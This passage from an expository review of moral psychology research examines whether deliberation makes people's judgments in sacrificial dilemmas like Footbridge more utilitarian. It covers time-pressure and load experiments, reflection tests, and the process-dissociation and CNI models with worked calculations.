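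The results for individual stories are harder to explain than the average. In Footbridge, 25% of the hurried people approved of the push, against 15% of those who had to wait. In Switch, the figures were 66% and 59%. Random guessing alone can't explain both differences. If 29% of the hurried group had guessed, approval would have risen from 15% to 25% in Footbridge but fallen from 59% to about 56% in Switch. A habit of falling back on inaction under pressure can't explain the differences either, because it would have lowered approval in both stories. In Lifeboat, hurried people were less likely to approve than delayed people (46% against 51%), and this difference became significant once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and country. Perhaps people with more time were more likely to notice that the injured man was going to die anyway. Deliberation would then have helped them notice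 a fact, which needn't favour one moral theory over another.

A 35-second deadline may not have put people under much time pressure. In the experiments by Białek and De Neys, people with only the easy dot pattern to remember took about 31 to 43 seconds on average to read and judge stories of similar length with no time limit. Tinghög and colleagues did test whether time pressure made people more intuitive. In a separate session, they asked participants to choose between drawing from a bowl of 10 jellybeans, 10% of them winners, and a bowl of 100, 9% of them winners. The large bowl contains more winners but gives a worse chance of drawing one. With a 7-second deadline, 33.8% chose the large bowl, compared with 18.3% after a delay. This shows that the 7-second limit affected a much simpler choice, but not that 35 seconds was short enough to prevent deliberation about a moral dilemma.

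Tinghög and colleagues also ran a load experiment with 311 Swedish students. Some watched a seven-minute video while ignoring words on the screen, and others did this and then kept seven-digit numbers in mind while judging the dilemmas. Students gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time under load and 50.7% without it. This difference was in the direction the model predicts, but again it was not significant. Only the Fumes dilemma showed a reliable effect, with utilitarian answers falling from 80% to 69% under load. Fumes is an impersonal dilemma, and the model predicts that deliberation matters less in those.

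### Does the utilitarian answer need deliberation?

Treatments meant to stop people from reasoning hardly reduce how often they give the utilitarian answer, though they should make that answer much rarer if people reach it by reasoning their way past an initial refusal. The treatments may be too weak, or many people may not need to reason to see that five deaths are worse than one. Several kinds of experiment favour the second explanation.

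The flaw that McGuire and colleagues found in the original response times is part of a wider problem. People take longer to give answers that are unusual for them. Someone who approves of nine sacrifices in ten will approve quickly and refuse slowly, while someone who refuses nine in ten will do the opposite. Since most people refuse in stories like Footbridge, approvals there will be slow on average even if nobody has overcome an initial impulse to refuse.

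Baron and Gürçay (2017) removed this problem in a meta-analysis of 26 datasets. They estimated how inclined each participant was to give utilitarian answers and how likely each dilemma was to produce refusals. They then compared response times at the point where the two balanced and a person was equally likely to approve or refuse. If utilitarian answers often come from correcting a first reaction, approvals should still be slower at that point, but they were not. Gürçay and Baron proposed instead that both answers are available from the start and compete, and that which one prevails depends on the person and the dilemma.

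People who refuse show signs of that competition. In a 2013 experiment by Koop, participants answered by moving a mouse pointer towards one of two corners of the screen. When the two considerations conflicted, the pointer's path bent more towards the other answer, and it bent as much for people who ended up refusing as for those who ended up approving. Refusers seem to feel drawn to saving the larger number, although this doesn't settle whether they feel it at once or after some thought.

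Białek and De Neys ran three experiments to test whether people who refuse to sacrifice someone consider the numbers even without deliberating. They wrote two versions of each dilemma. In one, the sacrifice would kill one person and save five, so concern for outcomes conflicts with aversion to harm. In the other, it would kill five and save one, so both count against it. If people consider the numbers only when they deliberate, those who refuse under cognitive load should feel equally sure in both versions. But they were less confident when refusing would let more people die, by about 0.65 of a point on a seven-point scale, and load did not change the size of this drop. The third experiment asked how difficult and how conflicted the decision felt instead of how confident people were, and the result was the same. With all three experiments pooled, the data favoured an account in which load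 had no influence over one in which it did by at least 32 to 1.

To keep cognitive load from interfering with comprehension, the researchers showed participants the background of the story before the dots and only the choice itself afterwards. Participants accepted the sacrifice far more often when it saved the larger number. If they had been too distracted to read the story, they would have accepted it equally often in both versions.

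The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers discarded about a quarter of their participants for failing to remember the dots, and applied a stricter standard to the group with the difficult pattern, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than their memory load. Participants also had no deadline, and often took 15 seconds or more to read the choice and decide. Remembering five dots makes it harder to think during that time, but surely not impossible.

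Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, dealt with the second problem by combining load with a deadline and asking each person the same question twice. Participants first answered in a hurry while remembering a dot pattern. They then saw the dilemma again and gave a final answer, with no pattern to remember and no time limit. This design can show how people who end up with the utilitarian answer got there. In more than 70% of the cases in which people finally chose the greater good, they had already chosen it the first time. On the corrective account, most of them should have refused at first and then changed their minds.

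People may stick to an answer they have just given for the sake of consistency, so the design probably understates how much they would change their minds if they came to the problem fresh. That can't explain why the hurried first answers were so often utilitarian. A defender of the dual-process model might say that people can do some reasoning even in a few seconds, since comparing five with one is very easy. But if people can reach the utilitarian answer so easily under time pressure and memory load, the reasoning behind it no longer has much to do with the effortful thinking that was supposed to set utilitarian judgment apart.

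What people find intuitive also seems to depend on how much is at stake on each side, as well as on which moral theory recommends the answer. Białek and De Neys report that Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) found that people approved of a sacrifice without effort when it would save thousands. The utilitarian answer can also be the intuitive one when it breaks only a minor rule. If a lie would save someone's life, for example, refusing to lie would take some thought.

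Bago and De Neys propose that people have both intuitions at once, and that the stronger one decides the first answer. Deliberation would then matter most for people whose two intuitions are nearly equal in strength, and it could tip them either way. Suppose that 55 of 100 people approve of a sacrifice when hurried. Given time to think, 15 of the 45 who refused switch to approving, and 10 of the 55 who approved switch to refusing. Approval rises to 60%, and 45 of those 60 people (75%) had approved from the start. A quarter of the participants changed their answer, but comparing average approval before and after would show a rise of only 5 points.

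## Are more reflective people more utilitarian?

On the dual-process model, people who habitually check their first impressions should approve of more sacrifices than people who don't. Paxton, Ungar and Greene found early support for this, a correlation of 0.39 between Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores and utilitarian answers, though in only 41 people. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, list three larger samples in which the correlation was 0.15, 0.08 and 0.00. Patil and colleagues had 1,236 people judge ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. Nearly all their measures of reasoning were associated with more utilitarian answers, but the average association was not significant. The data were about 2.5 times as likely if there was no association as if there was one, a ratio too small to settle the matter.

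The confusion may arise partly because counting approvals doesn't distinguish strong concern for outcomes from weak aversion to harm. Weak aversion is a serious possibility, since many studies have found that people with psychopathic traits also give more utilitarian answers.

### Process dissociation

In 2013 the psychologists Conway and Gawronski applied a method called process dissociation to this problem. Participants judge ten pairs of stories about harmful actions. In the "incongruent" story of each pair, the action does enough good to outweigh the harm, so someone concerned with outcomes would accept it and someone averse to causing harm would reject it. In the "congruent" story, a similar action does too little good to justify the harm, so both would reject it. In one pair, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving. The car will then hit an old woman in the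 incongruent version and a group of schoolchildren in the congruent version.

The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability U. When it does not, aversion to harm leads the person to reject the act with probability D. When neither tendency is at work, the person accepts the harm. Either tendency is enough for rejection in a congruent story, so the chance of rejection there is U + (1 − U) × D. In an incongruent story, only aversion to harm leads to rejection, so the chance is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) leaves D:

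U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose one person rejects 90% of the harms in congruent stories and 50% in incongruent ones, so U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. A second person also rejects 50% of the incongruent harms but only 60% of the congruent ones, so U = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and D = 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. An ordinary set of sacrificial dilemmas contains only incongruent stories, so both people would get the same score, although the first is much more sensitive to what the harm achieves and also more averse to causing it.

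The congruent stories also help explain why a person's answers change. Suppose the first person starts to reject a third of the incongruent harms instead of half. If this happened because U rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the person will reject 93% of the congruent harms. If it happened because D fell from 0.83 to 0.56, the person will reject 73% of them.

U and D describe patterns of answers, and each pattern can have several causes. Patil and colleagues point out that a high D may come from empathy with the victim or reluctance to act at all, and that a high U may partly reflect a wish to see oneself as a moral person.

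### Reasoning and the two tendencies

Patil and colleagues ran eight studies and report a total of 4,204 participants, although the sample sizes they list add up to 3,411. Two of the studies are the inconclusive ones with ordinary dilemmas. A third scanned the brains of 50 people and found that those who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker cortex in part of the right dorsolateral prefrontal area. It also used ordinary dilemmas, so it can't separate U from D.

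The other five studies, with 2,125 participants, used process dissociation. In the largest, each person took one of several measures of reasoning. Some were questionnaires about how much people enjoy thinking, how much they trust logic, and how willing they are to consider views they don't share. Others were tests, namely the CRT and a set of syllogisms. In the syllogisms, a valid argument could have a false conclusion and an invalid argument could have a true one, so people had to judge the logic and ignore their beliefs.

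People may describe themselves in questionnaires as more thoughtful than they are, so the remaining four studies used games that reveal whether a player plans ahead or acts by habit. In one, players choose a spaceship, fly to a planet and look for treasure. Suppose a ship that usually flies to the red planet happens to land on the blue one, and the player finds treasure there. A player who acts by habit takes the same ship again, while a player who plans takes the other ship, because that one usually goes to the blue planet.

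People who reasoned better or were more inclined to reason had significantly higher U scores when all the measures were pooled. The link was positive for every measure but one, though significant for only some of them. The pooled link with D was not significant. Patil and colleagues concluded that good reasoners approve of more sacrifices because they care more about the outcome, not because harm bothers them less.

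The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. The links with U were fairly consistent, but chance doesn't explain 60% of the variation in the links with D. The near-zero average for D could therefore combine some tests linked to more aversion to harm with others linked to less.

### Different tests, different answers

Byrd and Conway (2019) found such a difference between tests. People who did well on arithmetic puzzles like those in the CRT had higher U scores but not higher D scores, while people who did well on logical syllogisms had higher scores on both. If reflection itself favoured outcomes over rules, high scorers on both kinds of test should have shown that preference. The result suggests instead that people who are good at catching arithmetic slips are drawn to comparing numbers, while those who are good at catching logical slips take both outcomes and rules more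 seriously.

Two later projects used the same method. In a doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Simpson (2024) gave three samples a version of the CRT with new puzzles that participants were unlikely to know. In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) gave 428 Americans the CRT, syllogisms, a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, and Byrd and Conway's dilemmas.

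| | Measure | People | Correlation with U | Correlation with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson, students | CRT | 168 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Simpson, online workers | CRT | 268 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Simpson, students | CRT | 696 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Gouiran and Cova | CRT | 428 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Gouiran and Cova | Syllogisms | 428 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Gouiran and Cova | Open-minded thinking | 428 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

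Simpson's results are consistent and fit the dual-process model, though a correlation of 0.23 is modest. If both scores are bell-shaped, people in the upper half of CRT scores average about 0.37 standard deviations higher on U than people in the lower half. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because a three-puzzle test is a noisy measure of how much someone tends to reflect.

Like Byrd and Conway, Gouiran and Cova found that syllogism scores were linked to both U and D, but they found no link between the CRT and U. Familiarity with the CRT puzzles does not seem to explain this, since the link was also absent among people who had seen at most one of them before. But CRT scores in this sample were almost unrelated to the other measures of reflection, so the CRT may not have measured reflection well.

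Differences in how carefully people read, rather than in their respect for moral rules, may explain the links with D. Suppose again that a person rejects 90% of congruent harms and 50% of incongruent ones. If careless reading leads this person to approve of some pointless harms by mistake, so that rejections of congruent harms fall to 70% and nothing else changes, U drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and D drops from 0.83 to 0.63. Because carelessness lowers both scores, any test on which careful people do better will tend to correlate with both U and D, even if careful and careless people have the same moral views.

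Gouiran and Cova's data fit this explanation. Their participants approved of an average of 3.3 of the ten pointless harms, and those who did worse on the syllogisms approved of more. When Gouiran and Cova excluded everyone who had approved of more than three, the links with D disappeared. The links with U shrank to 0.24 for syllogisms and 0.17 for open-minded thinking, but remained significant. Those figures aren't unbiased estimates, because the answers used to exclude people are also used to calculate U. Still, the results make it more likely that reflective people really are more sensitive to outcomes, and less likely that they are more averse to harm.

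### Allowed or required?

Most of these studies asked whether the harmful act was acceptable or appropriate, but a utilitarian thinks it is required. Gouiran and Cova describe two studies in which Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015) let people say that a sacrifice was permissible but optional. People with higher CRT scores chose this answer more often, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.29, but were no more likely to call the sacrifice permissible and required.

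Royzman and his colleagues suggested that reflective people see more sides of a problem, and so hesitate to rule either option out. Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people may also be more lenient about wrongdoing. To test this, they wrote ten short stories about minor wrongs that leave little room for nuance, such as one about a woman who leaves her dog's mess in a park because she has no bag. People who did better on the syllogisms or scored higher for open-minded thinking judged these acts less harshly. But leniency statistically accounted for only about a seventh of the link between reasoning and U.

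The researchers also asked whether people had a moral duty to commit the harm. People who scored higher on the syllogisms or the open-mindedness questionnaire gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers (correlations of about −0.15), though careless participants who say yes to everything could produce part of this result too. But among people who had seen at most one of the CRT's puzzles before, those with higher CRT scores were slightly more likely to call the harm a duty (a correlation of 0.15). They also approved of more pointless harms, so their answers may not come from a belief in doing the most good. Whether reflective people tend to accept the strict utilitarian claim that one must sacrifice the few therefore depends on which test of reflection one trusts.

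### Intelligence

The CRT measures ability as well as the habit of checking, and Bostyn and colleagues tested whether ability alone makes a difference. Their three studies had 675 participants. Two samples of Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve up to 45 logic problems, and a sample of Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test that researchers often use as a quick measure of intelligence. One of the student samples then judged process-dissociation dilemmas, and the other two samples rated the options in ordinary dilemmas.

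The pooled correlation between intelligence and utilitarian judgment was −0.02, which was not significant. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no link as if there was the expected positive one. This ratio ranged from 2.7 to almost 200 depending on how large a link was expected, but it always favoured no link. The correlation with deontological judgment was 0.04, also not significant.

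Bostyn and colleagues conclude that any link between deliberation and utilitarian judgment must come from people's motivation to think rather than their ability. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because if reasoning leads people to the utilitarian answer, those who reason better should be more likely to reach it. They don't accept that the reasoning is so easy that nearly everyone can do it, because they think the hard part of a dilemma is weighing several moral norms against the benefit, not seeing that five is more than one. They suggest that people who like to think may take longer, which gives their first emotional reaction time to fade. But if that were the main reason, people who like to think should have had lower D scores in Patil and colleagues' studies, and on average they did not.

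### Sacrificing oneself

A utilitarian who would push a stranger off a bridge to save five people should also be willing to jump if that would save them. Simpson wrote ten pairs of dilemmas to test whether reflective people also accept this duty of self-sacrifice. In one pair, you are driving and can avoid hitting people only by steering off a cliff to your death. One version has five people in the road, and the other has a single person older than you.

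Simpson used the same equations but replaced refusal to do harm with refusal to sacrifice oneself. This gives a second U score, for sacrificing oneself when it does more good, and an altruism score, for sacrificing oneself whether or not it does. He expected no link between the CRT and the new U score, because his earlier study, which did not use process dissociation, had found none. But the correlations in his three samples were 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, all significant. They were weaker than the correlations for sacrificing others, especially in the largest sample. People with higher CRT scores did not have higher altruism scores, and in the online sample their altruism scores were slightly lower.

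This finding is limited because the new U score measures how much a person's answers depend on the good that the sacrifice does, not how much the person is prepared to give up. Suppose one participant condemns selfishness in 90% of the cases where the sacrifice would do more good and in 60% of the others, while a second condemns it in 60% and 10% respectively. The second has the higher U (0.5 versus 0.3) but demands sacrifice less often in both kinds of case, including the kind where a utilitarian would insist on it.

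Gouiran and Cova found something similar when they asked directly about such demands. They told a separate sample of 455 people about characters who decline to make large sacrifices to help others, for example by buying a house instead of giving the money to charity. Participants who did better on the CRT and the syllogisms were less likely to condemn these characters, so they gave fewer utilitarian answers. Both findings make sense if reflective people distinguish more sharply between useful and useless sacrifices but don't think morality demands more of them.

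### Would reflecting change a person's mind?

Even if reflection and U are reliably linked, reflection may not cause U, because something else may shape both how people think and what they approve of.

Religion is one candidate, since other studies have found that religious people have lower CRT and U scores on average. Suppose half of a group is religious. Among the religious, 30% are reflective and 30% approve of the push. Among the others, both figures are 60%. Within each half, reflective and unreflective people approve equally often. Then 50% of the reflective people in the whole group approve, against 41% of the unreflective, although reflection has no effect on anyone's answer.

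Sex could work the same way. Men score higher than women on CRT-style arithmetic puzzles, and a meta-analysis with 6,100 participants found that they also have higher U scores. Numerical skill might make people better at the puzzles and more inclined to count lives. Education might improve reasoning and also expose people to utilitarian arguments. Simpson also suggests autistic traits, which other studies have linked to both higher CRT scores and more utilitarian answers.

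Few of the studies deal with these possibilities. Simpson adjusted for sex in his first two samples, and the links between the CRT and both U scores remained significant. He couldn't do this in his largest sample because he forgot to ask about sex. Patil and colleagues' main analyses relate each measure of reasoning to U and D without any adjustment, and Bostyn and colleagues report simple correlations. Gouiran and Cova suggest that religion and politics might influence both reflection and leniency, but they don't adjust for either. None of these main analyses adjusts for numerical skill or education. Simpson's student samples provide some evidence that education doesn't explain the link with U, since students at the same university have had similar amounts of schooling and the link was no weaker among them than among online workers.

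Adjusting for every other variable wouldn't show whether reflection makes people more utilitarian either. Reflection could make some people more utilitarian by leading them to give up their religion, and an analysis that adjusts for religion would remove that effect along with the misleading part of the correlation.

Experiments avoid these problems by assigning the treatment at random. Simpson told some participants to rely on reason rather than emotion and others to do the opposite. Among 268 online workers, the instruction made no significant difference to either U score. Among 696 students, those told to use reason had higher U scores, by 0.28 standard deviations for sacrificing oneself and 0.15 for sacrificing others. The difference for sacrificing others just reached significance, on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction.

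The instruction to use reason also lowered D, by 0.27. So when it came to harming others, the instruction reduced aversion to harm at least as much as it raised concern for outcomes. Process dissociation was meant to distinguish between these two explanations, and here both seem partly right. The experiment also had no group without instructions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from appealing to reason and how much from appealing to emotion.

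Other experiments that manipulate deliberation give less support. Conway and Gawronski's cognitive load experiment found a large effect on utilitarian inclinations, 0.73 of a standard deviation, but it had only 57 participants. The smaller of the two meta-analyses includes 12 studies, with 2,577 participants, that allow process dissociation. Their average effect on U was 0.11 in the predicted direction, which was not significant and was less than a third of the gap in U between people in the upper and lower halves of Simpson's CRT scores. A lifelong habit of reflection may change people in ways that a few minutes of reflection cannot, but researchers would have to follow the same people as their habits changed to find out.

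## Does thinking about reasons strengthen moral rules?

Deadlines and memory tasks change how much people think but don't control what they think about. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, call these the degree and the content of reflection.

In experiments by Ng and colleagues, thinking about reasons made people's answers conform more closely to moral norms and had no consistent effect on their sensitivity to consequences. The dual-process model instead suggests that thinking about reasons should make people more utilitarian, since searching for reasons should lead them to compare costs and benefits. Some psychologists expect no effect at all, because they believe that people make up reasons to defend a verdict they have already reached by intuition. How much the experiments tell us depends partly on the model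 Ng and colleagues used to measure conformity to norms and sensitivity to consequences.

### The CNI model

Process dissociation separates concern for outcomes from aversion to harm, but the choice in its stories is always whether to do something that causes harm. Someone who rejects every such act may be following a rule against harming people, or may simply prefer to do nothing. Gawronski and Ng (2024) distinguish these possibilities in *Beyond Trolleyology* with a changed version of Footbridge. The large man is about to fall in front of the trolley, which would kill him and save the five, and you can save him by grabbing his arm. A person who follows the usual norms about harm and rescue won't push him in the original story but will grab his arm in the new one, while a person who prefers inaction will do neither.

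*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate the two tendencies. Each story comes in four versions. In one story, you direct a hospital where a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can give her a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but will kill her, which a norm against killing prohibits. In the other two, she will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment. A norm of saving lives requires sending her home, but doing so may spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. Killing her therefore does more good than harm only if the virus is deadly, and sending her home does so only if it isn't.

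In the model, each answer results from up to three steps, which form a branching diagram called a processing tree. With probability C, consequences settle the answer, and the person approves of the act only if its benefits exceed its costs. If consequences don't settle it, norms settle it with probability N, and the person approves of required acts and rejects prohibited ones. If neither settles it, the person rejects the act with probability I and approves of it with probability 1 − I. An I above 0.5 indicates a general preference for inaction.

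A prohibited act that does more good than harm has the same structure as Footbridge. People can come to approve of it in two ways. Either consequences settle the answer, or neither consequences nor norms do and the person leans towards acting:

P(approve) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

In the third experiment by Ng and colleagues, the group that thought about reasons had C = 0.25, N = 0.67 and I = 0.59. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.33 × 0.41 = 0.35. Participants read 12 stories of this kind, so they should have approved of 4.2 acts on average, and they did. The other three versions work the same way:

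| Version | Chance of approval | Predicted approvals out of 12 | Actual approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| Prohibited act, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Required act, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 10.25 | 10.28 |
| Required act, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 7.25 | 7.12 |

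The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted the three parameters to these same answers. The model could still have fit badly, since three parameters can't reproduce every possible set of four averages. A person's C and N scores also seem fairly stable. When 195 Americans took the test twice, a month apart, their two C scores correlated at 0.81 and their two N scores at 0.84. The correlation for I was only 0.41, so findings about inaction are less dependable.

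### Three experiments on reasons

In each of the three experiments, participants read 48 stories and said whether the act in each one was acceptable. The researchers told one group to think about reasons that would justify their answers and warned them that they would have to explain their reasoning at the end. They told another group to trust their first gut reactions and said they would not have to explain them. The third experiment added a group that had to take a moment to think about their gut reactions but did not have to explain them either. If any kind of thinking makes people follow norms more closely, this group should have resembled the one that thought about reasons.

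| | People | N, gut reaction | N, reasons | Difference in N (*d*) | C, gut reaction | C, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, American online workers | 165 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Second experiment, American students | 249 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Third experiment, British online workers | 503 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Thinking about reasons raised N significantly in all three experiments. The third experiment added a group who thought about their gut reactions, which did not raise N significantly. Their N was 0.59, about the same as for people who simply went with their gut and well below that of people who thought about reasons (*d* = 0.46). C rose significantly only in the second experiment, and when the researchers pooled all three, it was 0.26 whether or not people thought about reasons. The effect on I was also inconsistent,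 with people who thought about reasons leaning slightly more towards action in the first experiment and more towards inaction in the second.

A study that used only dilemmas like Footbridge would not have detected the effect on norms. In the second experiment, the gut-reaction group approved of 5.24 out of 12 prohibited but beneficial acts on average, and the reasons group approved of 5.16. According to the model, the rise in C alone would have added about 0.3 approvals, but the rises in N and I subtracted more than that. Some of the near-zero results in the two meta-analyses of deliberation could be due to similar opposing effects.

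The difference in N doesn't seem to come from thinking for longer. In the first experiment, people who thought about reasons took longer on average, but mostly because a few of them were very slow. Without the slowest participants, the two groups took about the same time, and N still differed (*d* = 0.47). In the third experiment, all three groups averaged 27 or 28 seconds per story. But these similar times also raise a doubt about the comparison, because people who follow their first reaction ought to be faster than people who look for reasons. Perhaps reading took up most of the time, or many people in the gut-reaction group deliberated anyway. Ng and colleagues didn't check what participants were thinking about, because asking them might itself have made them look for reasons.

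The effect is also smaller than the values of *d* suggest. In the third experiment, people who thought about reasons approved of 0.48 and 0.32 fewer acts out of 12 in the two prohibited versions than people who went with their gut, and 0.15 and 0.28 more in the two required versions. These differences are only 1 to 4 percentage points. Ng and colleagues fitted the model to each group's answers as a whole, which treats the answers as independent even though each person gave 48 of them. This probably makes the estimates look more precise, and the values of *d* larger, than they should be. When the researchers left out five stories with possible design faults, or calculated the scores by a simpler method, the effect on N had the same direction but was much smaller. The effect is probably not a fluke, though, because it appeared in all three experiments, and the researchers registered their plans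 for the second and third in advance.

### Answers that are easy to defend

The instructions to think about reasons also made people expect to explain themselves, while the other groups knew they would not have to. That expectation alone can change answers, because some answers are safer to defend to a stranger. Gawronski and Ng report that people usually see someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for several as more trustworthy and of better character than someone who agrees to it. In other studies, participants' guesses about how a morally exceptional person would answer the CNI stories had a higher N than their guesses about an average person. So participants who expected to explain themselves may have chosen answers that would make them look good.

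On this explanation, people may have anticipated having to explain their verdict and picked the one that would be easier to justify, without discovering any reason that changed their minds. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish this from sincere reasoning about duties. A group that thought about reasons but knew nobody would ask for them would help to separate the two, as would a group that expected to explain its gut reactions.

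However, people often discuss moral questions with others, so having to give reasons that others could accept may be a normal part of moral reflection rather than a distortion of it. If so, the experiments provide some evidence about that kind of reflection, but less about what a person would conclude alone and with no audience.

It is also unclear whether the effect extends to behaviour. The stories are hypothetical, although the researchers based them on real events, such as the debate over bringing an American doctor with Ebola home from Liberia in 2014. Participants judged whether acts were acceptable, and other studies have found that N is lower when people say what they would do instead. Two studies with about 270 Americans each did, however, link N to real conduct. People predicted coin flips and could lie about how many they got right. Those with a higher N were less dishonest, both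 when lying earned them a chance of a bonus and when it raised money for charity. People with a higher C weren't significantly more willing to lie for charity. But these are correlations, and nobody in those studies had to think about reasons first.

### Load and deadlines

Studies that use the CNI model to measure the effects of load and time pressure have produced mixed results. Gawronski and colleagues ran two load experiments, each with 194 American online workers, and compared a hard memory task with an easier one. The hard task made people more inclined towards inaction but didn't affect their sensitivity to consequences (C) or to norms (N). In ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, where the utilitarian answer is to act, this would reduce the number of utilitarian answers and look like support for the dual-process model, even though neither sensitivity had changed.

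Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021) found a different effect of time pressure in a study of 199 people in Germany. It lowered C and left N and I unchanged, as one would expect if comparing costs and benefits takes time. Their second study, with 168 people, compared instructions to think carefully with instructions to answer quickly and intuitively, and found no significant difference in any of the three parameters. People who took longer to answer did have a higher N, but they may have differed from faster people in other ways.

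Gawronski and Ng pooled these studies with the experiments on reasons and with studies of people's thinking habits. Reflection had a correlation of 0.08 with C (95% interval 0.02 to 0.14), 0.12 with N (0.04 to 0.20) and zero with I. The dual-process model predicts the link with C. It can also explain the lack of a link with I, if a preference for inaction comes from an automatic feeling about causing harm. But it doesn't predict the link with N.

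The average for N should be read with some caution because it includes the experiments on reasons, where N rose most consistently. In the other studies, load and deadlines did not affect N, while Americans who enjoy thinking had a higher N. The intervals for C and N also overlap a good deal. The pooled results therefore don't establish that reflection in general favours norms over consequences, but they are evidence against the view that it affects only how people weigh consequences.

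### What the parameters measure

Quinlan and Cohen argue that their objection to yes-or-no answers also applies to process dissociation and the CNI model, because both models fix in advance which answer each process yields and assume that the processes never make mistakes. When consequences decide an answer in the CNI model, the person always chooses the option with the better results. The processing tree has no branch for someone who tries to choose that option but gets it wrong, so the model counts the mistake as a lack of sensitivity to consequences. The model also allows only three influences on an answer, and a single one decides each time.

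Mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the effect of reasons on N. If people in both groups make mistakes equally often, the mistakes won't create a difference between the groups. People who expect to explain themselves might read more carefully and make fewer mistakes, but then C should rise as well. In the third experiment, replacing 7% of the reasons group's answers with coin flips would lower N from 0.67 to 0.61, the value in the gut-reaction group. It would also lower C from 0.25 to 0.23, but the gut-reaction group's C was 0.27. The first experiment doesn't fit this explanation either, because C was no higher with reasons than without. In the second experiment, C and N rose together, so greater care could account for much of that result.

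The assumption about which answer each process yields is a bigger problem. Suppose a participant refuses to give the student the lethal drug because she thinks people will stop trusting hospitals that kill their patients, and more will die as a result. She is reasoning entirely about consequences, but the model counts her refusal as insensitivity to consequences, and it may raise her N. Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin had raised a related objection in 2020, when they found that participants often disagreed with the researchers about which option the norms or the consequences favoured.

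Gawronski and Ng reply that the model describes patterns of answers, not the thoughts behind them. A person's answers can conform to a rule even if the person never consciously applies it, and N measures only whether the answers conform. They wrote this before Quinlan and Cohen's critique appeared, but it also answers part of that critique, because researchers can define N as a pattern of answers and test whether an instruction changes it. On that definition, however, a higher N is not evidence that people reasoned about duties. Ng and colleagues accept this and say that participants may have thought of many kinds of reasons.

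Looking for reasons did not make people noticeably more willing to sacrifice one person for a greater good, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the model. In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons approved of slightly fewer prohibited but beneficial acts than people who went with their gut, though none of these differences was clearly significant. In the pooled data, approval was 0.09 standard deviations lower among people who thought about reasons, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.22 lower to 0.04 higher.

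It is harder to say whether thinking about reasons strengthened people's commitment to rules. Quinlan and Cohen favour psychological value theory, a single-process account in which people try to choose the option that seems more valuable. Perceived value fluctuates, so people are slower and less consistent when the options seem close in value. The theory explains the reluctance to push the man in Footbridge as a bias towards inaction, but that bias can't explain a higher N, because people with a higher N approve of more acts that rules require and reject more acts that rules prohibit.

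A change in perceived value could also explain it. In the hospital story, the act either kills or saves one particular student. If thinking about reasons led people to value her life more, they would reject the lethal drug more often and send her home for treatment more often, so N would rise even if they weren't following a rule. Gawronski and Ng report that people with more empathic concern have a higher N, which fits both explanations equally well. Stories about a norm that protects nobody in particular, such as keeping a promise to someone who has died, could help distinguish them.

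## Do utilitarian answers show concern for everyone or tolerance of harm?

Utilitarianism requires people to be willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and also to give everyone's well-being equal weight. For someone in a rich country, the second requirement could mean giving much of their income to strangers abroad. Psychologists now study the two parts separately, as instrumental harm (harming some people to bring about a greater good) and impartial beneficence (concern for everyone's welfare, without favouring oneself or people close to oneself). Sacrificial dilemmas test only attitudes to instrumental harm. In Footbridge, the man on the bridge and the five workmen are all strangers, and the participant gives up nothing by pushing.

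A person might therefore approve of the push out of concern for everyone, or because the thought of killing a stranger doesn't trouble them much. If deliberation only makes harm seem more acceptable, it isn't leading people to concern for everyone, which is the central idea of utilitarianism.

### Antisocial traits and impartial concern

Bartels and Pizarro (2011) reported in *The mismeasure of morals* that people with antisocial personality traits gave more utilitarian answers. Other teams have found the same link in clinical psychopaths and in ordinary people who score high on psychopathy questionnaires. This would be odd if the answers expressed concern for everyone, since psychopaths are known for caring only about themselves.

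Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) suggest an explanation in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. A utilitarian counts everyone's good and an egoist counts only his own, but both compare costs and benefits, and both think that common moral rules are worth following only when this has good results. In Footbridge the egoist has nothing to gain either way, but he doesn't feel bound by the rule against killing, and saving the larger number at least resembles the way he makes other decisions.

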